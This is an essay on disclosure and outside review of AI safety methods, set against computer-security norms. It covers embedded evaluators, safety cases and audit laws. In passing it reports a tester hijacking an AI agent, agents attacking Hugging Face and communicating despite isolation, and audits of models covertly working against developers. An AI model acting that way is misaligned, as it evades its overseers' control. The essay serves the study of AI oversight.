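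They also recommend inviting criticism and agreeing in advance how to handle it. Software companies used to answer reports of flaws with legal threats more often than they do now, and many now pay for such reports. But many AI companies' terms of service still forbid or discourage the work needed to find faults, and developers have told some researchers to redact their findings.

Public trust is another reason for openness. Most people cannot judge encryption or AI themselves and often cannot avoid using it, so they depend on institutions to check it for them.

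Hall and colleagues illustrate this with anonymised data. Companies and public bodies released records, including Netflix viewing histories, after removing people's names. Experts had already expressed doubts, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in the data. Nobody could take back the records already online. The episode is a reason both to publish attacks and to avoid publishing data too early.

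Hall and colleagues concede that AI differs from computer security in several ways. Engineers can usually describe a secure system without revealing the private data inside it. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data, which may be private, and even limited access to the model can expose some of that data. It is also less clear whom a researcher should warn about a fault. If a model repeats memorised personal information, the developer, the owner of the data and the person it describes may all have a claim to know, and their interests may conflict.

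The difference that matters most for alignment is that publishing the measure a model is trained to score well on can make the system worse at its job. By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research. They still favour openness about such measures, because nobody can understand a system well without knowing what its developers optimised it for.

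Their paper draws on a field's experience and does not compare open and closed AI companies. It is a good reason to make the company justify its secrecy, but a company cannot use it to estimate how much a particular disclosure would improve safety. Park and Park's model, in which secrecy discourages well-meaning searchers more than hostile ones, has the same limitation.

### Reasons for withholding methods

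Companies fear that disclosure would help their rivals. Hall and colleagues reply that software companies made the same argument, and that more openness does not seem to have crippled their industry. This reply is weaker for AI because a company's training recipe is a large part of what it has to sell, whereas a phone network sold calls and could have published its cipher without giving away its business. The reply is stronger for narrower items, such as the instructions for human raters or the written policy used in deliberative alignment. These are easy to copy, but outsiders could learn a great deal from them about which behaviour the company rewards.

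Disclosure could also speed up the development of more capable systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reported in November 2026 that scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the report's many redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

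That is a reasonable argument for withholding the causes of faster progress, but withholding them can leave readers unable to evaluate important claims. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers learn that METR found no significant obstacle to further acceleration but cannot judge how it reached that view. The argument is also much weaker for methods that only make a model more honest. RLHF is a hard case because it makes models both better behaved and more useful.

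Misuse is another worry. Hall and colleagues compare it with the old dispute over encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects journalists and dissidents. Security researchers overwhelmingly favoured developing such tools in the open. Hall and colleagues admit that the answer depends on the context, and that fears of an existential risk from AI have no counterpart in security. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity is a better comparison, because flaws there are similarly hard to fix. A description of how to train a model to admit its mistakes would help criminals very little. But if someone finds a list of requests that get past a filter, the company should fix the filter before anyone publishes the list, because criminals could make good use of it.

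The case for secrecy is strongest for current test questions, because publishing them can put them into the next model's training data. A company can still publish how it writes and scores a test, release old questions when it retires them, and let outside reviewers keep their own questions. The company then has to keep writing new questions, much as users of a cipher have to replace their keys.

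### Review without full publication

A company that doesn't publish its methods can still show them to reviewers who agree to keep some of what they see confidential. How much everyone else can rely on their verdict depends on who chose the reviewers, what they saw and what they may publish.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Anyone can do this without being chosen, though usually with access only to the public product. Government testers did something similar with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws that it first thought attackers couldn't use. The center then combined them with a way to hijack the agent. The resulting attack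 worked about half the time and could take over the computer systems the agent had access to in that session. OpenAI published an account two months after the work.

This works well for faults that someone can demonstrate and engineers can patch. A tendency to deceive may need retraining to remove, and the company can dispute whether it is a fault. A researcher who can use only the public product may also never see it.

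Invited evaluators see more, but the company chooses them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the most capable internal models of several companies, including their raw chains of thought. It wrote private reports first, and each company then approved which non-public information could be published. Invited reviewers can still be critical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size and the wording of its questions, among other faults.

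### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

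Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

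OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has the clearest assignment. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
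- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use is more useful than a general assurance that the models are safe, because one well-documented incident could refute it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for a six-week review due to begin in early December. Transluce's staff will examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, read raw chains of thought and use at least one internal model. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

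That falls short of what Sam Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

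Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this point comes from Apollo's own announcement. As thezvi points out, a more basic gap is that none of the four reviews checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

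Money is a separate problem. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, though they still depend on the companies for access.

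| Form of review | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What may appear in public | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Nobody; anyone may look | Usually the public product | The flaw, after a delay | Common for security flaws, unsettled for alignment faults |
| Invited evaluators | The company | Selected models, data and reasoning | Findings, without the non-public details the company withholds | Several published reports |
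| METR at Anthropic | The company | Roughly what its risk teams see, with some exclusions | Findings, subject to narrow redactions | Under way since October |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company, which also approves each person | Selected models, tests and records | Findings on released models, subject to redactions | Agreed, and due to start in December |

### Safety cases and audit laws

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has proposed requiring one for frontier training, the training of the most capable models. The company would write the case itself, so the requirement would mean little unless somebody independent could read the evidence and reject the argument. METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report shows that a company can write a detailed case that does not support its conclusion. Transluce's agreement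 gives it some of OpenAI's safety case documents, so outside review has begun on a small scale, but only by invitation.

A safety case has one advantage over a system card because it has to connect each test result to a claim, which lets a reviewer look for the weakest step. OpenAI similarly recommends that outside evaluators' reports specify which claim a test is meant to support.

Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 are meant to require outside review, which would stop a company from avoiding unwelcome scrutiny by not inviting reviewers. But a required audit still isn't independent if the company can pick a lenient auditor, limit the records the auditor sees or delete findings. A strong law would have a public body approve the auditors, guarantee them access to training records and private interviews with staff, and make the company justify each redaction to an outside party.

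At the federal level, outside auditing of AI companies was still voluntary in the autumn of 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies pledged in the White House Accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In the same article, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. A law requiring audits would not fix this, because even an auditor with access to all of a company's documents would lack a reliable way to predict how a model will behave in new situations.

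### Using the standard method when there is none

A company has no alignment equivalent of AES to switch to, but it could decline to deploy the system, use it only where failure is tolerable, build the safeguards from parts that people can analyse and replace, or help create a vetted method through public contests.

**Not deploying** follows the rule most closely, and Dai supports a pause or halt in AI development. In the meantime, people would go without useful systems, and a company that stopped alone might lose its lead to a less careful one. Developers would also learn less about how their methods fail in use. An unreleased model can still do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's staff do much of their research with unreleased models. To have much effect, a decision not to deploy must also cover powerful uses inside the company, and sometimes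 further training.

**The method is suitable only where failure is tolerable.** Even a perfect score in OpenAI's scheming exercise would have been consistent with a failure rate of 0.23 percent. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 similar tasks a day would fail about 23 times. That may be acceptable if the agent drafts letters that a person reads before sending, but not if it can delete a hospital's records. A company can therefore start by giving the agent limited permissions, require approval for irreversible actions, and expand the permissions only when evidence supports it.

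Human approval removes much of the saving that made the agent attractive, and people who approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them. Thousands of copies of a model also share the same faults, so one unusual event could make them all fail at once. The TEA1 case showed that customers also need to know the limits.

**Companies should choose designs that people can analyse and replace.** No one can analyse a large trained model as fully as a cipher, but engineers can analyse much of what surrounds it, including its permissions, the network it can reach and the mechanism that shuts it down. They can also replace these parts without retraining the model. A company that replaces a faulty safeguard should also make sure that no agent can fall back on the old one, the way phones with the stronger cipher A5/3 could fall back on A5/2.

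Simple safeguards need adversarial testing too, as OpenAI learned when agents it meant to keep apart communicated anyway. Strict limits also make a system less useful and don't improve the model's aims.

In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai makes the related suggestion that designers try to avoid depending on disputed philosophical ideas and explain why the result would be acceptable under each view that people seriously hold. A system that only checks mathematical proofs can probably meet this standard, but it would be much harder for one that advises governments on what is right. Following the suggestion therefore means giving up or postponing some of the most ambitious uses.

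Dai also proposes work on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, in the hope of a breakthrough that everyone could accept after long review. A commenter found it odd to warn people against relying on their own metaethics and then recommend metaphilosophy. Dai answered that far more effort had already gone into metaethics, so an easy discovery was less likely there. He does not think success in metaphilosophy is very likely either, and no company can plan a release around it.

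**The field should organise public contests.** NIST's contests gave cryptographers a supply of designs to break and a public record of which ones survived. The organisers of an alignment contest could give every team the same open model and ask for a method with a precise claim, such as that it reveals any hidden objective of a certain kind. Other teams would train models with hidden objectives to try to defeat the method. This would avoid a weakness of ARC's contest, where most counterexamples were descriptions that nobody had to run. The organisers would publish the rules and scoring but keep the final set of models secret, and would not enter methods of their own.

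Companies may not think they have time for such a contest. NIST needed about three years to choose AES, and a new generation of AI models can appear within months. A method that survives on a small open model may fail on a larger one, and entrants may learn to win the contest without solving the wider problem. Companies would also have to pay for the computing and submit some of their own methods, which outsiders might then break in public.

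These answers suit different systems. A company can reasonably rely on imperfect methods for an ordinary chatbot while supporting contests and outside review. An agent that can spend money or change other people's computers also needs tight permissions and replaceable safeguards. If a system might resist correction, the cautious course is to hold it back until there is much better evidence.

Somebody has to tell the people who make that decision how weak the evidence is. Dai advises researchers who cannot find a design free of disputed assumptions to say so to their bosses, company boards, officials and the public, and not to let them accept a solution that hides the problem. An employee who does this may delay a product and damage their own career, which is a good reason to let outside reviewers speak to staff in private.
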